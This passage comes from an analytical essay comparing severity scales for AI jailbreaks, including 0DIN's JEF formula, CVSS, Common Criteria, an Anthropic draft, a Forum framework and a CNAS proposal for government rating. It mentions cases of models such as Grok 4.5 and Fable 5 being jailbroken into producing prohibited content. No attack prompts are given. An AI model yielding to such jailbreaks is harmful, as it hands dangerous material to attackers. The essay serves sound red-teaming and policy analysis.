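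The general manual gives one rating for finding and exploiting a weakness together. Smart card evaluators instead score the two phases separately and add the scores, which is close to the distinction between discovery effort and deployment effort. Their scheme would describe the two techniques in the worked example more fully than any of the others, because it records time, skill and equipment for each phase. However, it fails to measure consequences, so an attack that reveals a joke can have the same attack potential as one that shuts down a power station.

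At the opposite extreme is the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) from 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates the score as

JEF = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

BV is the share of vendors whose models are vulnerable, and BM is the share of models that are vulnerable. RT, for retargetability, is the share of subjects to which the technique can be adapted. FD is the average fidelity of the output, where fidelity measures how much prohibited content the model produces in areas such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects, and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95.

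The formula doesn't include the attacker's skill, the time or computing used, or whether the answer was already available elsewhere. The single prompt and the loop would get the same score if they worked on the same models. A flawless jailbreak of one model from one vendor, adaptable to every subject, scores 6.65 in a test of ten models from five vendors, less than 0DIN's patchier example. If that model were the only one able to do an expert hacker's work, the ranking would be badly misleading. The formula is easier to defend for a bounty programme. 0DIN already has a working technique when it scores one, all the inputs come from tests that it can repeat, and a jailbreak that works on many vendors' models concerns more vendors.

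| Scale | Human effort | Compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Ease of weaponization; specialist work under discoverability | No entry | Whether the technique is public or confidential |
| The Forum's framework | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Ease of discovery |
| CVSS 3.1 | Only indirectly, through attack complexity | No entry | Attack vector; privileges required |
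| Common Criteria | Time; expertise | Equipment | Knowledge of the product; window of opportunity |
| JEF | No entry | No entry | No entry |

### Judgement calls in the scores

Much of the wording in both jailbreak scales leaves room for disagreement. Two careful people could differ over whether a technique "significantly accelerates" experts, or over how much someone can know and still count as a novice. There is little research to help with the second question, since hardly any experiments have tested what beginners can do with a finished jailbreak. If one rater scores a jailbreak one point higher than another does on each of the Forum's four ratings, their totals differ by four out of a possible 12. Anthropic reports no test of agreement between raters in its draft. Kumari writes that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. Several teams could easily score the same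 jailbreaks separately and publish how much their scores differ.

One problem with discoverability is that it depends partly on how the person who found the technique behaves. Anthropic gives 0 points if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, even though somebody else may find it the next day. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies also jailbroke Fable 5 within days of its release. If they used the same technique as Amazon, it was easy to find, and Amazon's discretion would have been a poor reason for a low score.

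The moving baseline is the most contentious feature, though the argument for it is strong. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one model prevents little harm and inconveniences defenders. Without a moving baseline, developers would also have to keep treating every old trick as an emergency. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that produces an attack to overload a website. Black-market services already sell such attacks, and models with fewer safeguards will help with them, so the capability gain is 0.

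But this means one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of another company's jailbreaks. FAR.AI's search found universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 for about $58 each, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* points out that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. If jailbroken competitors count as existing tools, two developers whose equally capable models have both been broken could each rate their own jailbreak 0 by pointing to the other. Both would be right about the marginal effect of fixing only one model, so neither would have a reason to fix its own first. A sensible rule would include other models in the baseline only as they behave with their safeguards working, along with open models that anyone can run without safeguards.

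Under both scales, a jailbreak's score can also fall over time without anyone fixing the jailbreak. One rated severe in 2026 may score 0 in 2028 because better tools have appeared. A falling average score would therefore not necessarily mean that safeguards had improved. To keep old ratings usable, developers would have to publish the date of each rating and the tools used for comparison.

It also matters who does the scoring. Both scales come from companies whose products they rate, or from a body that those companies support. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that labs listen to its reports but dispute their severity and set their own timetable for fixes. An outside researcher could cite a shared scale in such a dispute, but it would not help much if the company still had the final say on capability gain, especially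 since outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison.

CNAS proposes that the government do the rating instead. CNAS's four axes are universality, depth (whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended autonomous work), "unlocks" (how dangerous the output is) and diffusion (how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth is a useful addition because neither company-backed scale rates it separately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate the risk. Those tests would have supplied the comparison that was missing in June. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which CNAS names as the source of the order against Fable 5, so a CAISI rating that week would have come from the same department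 that had to justify the ban.
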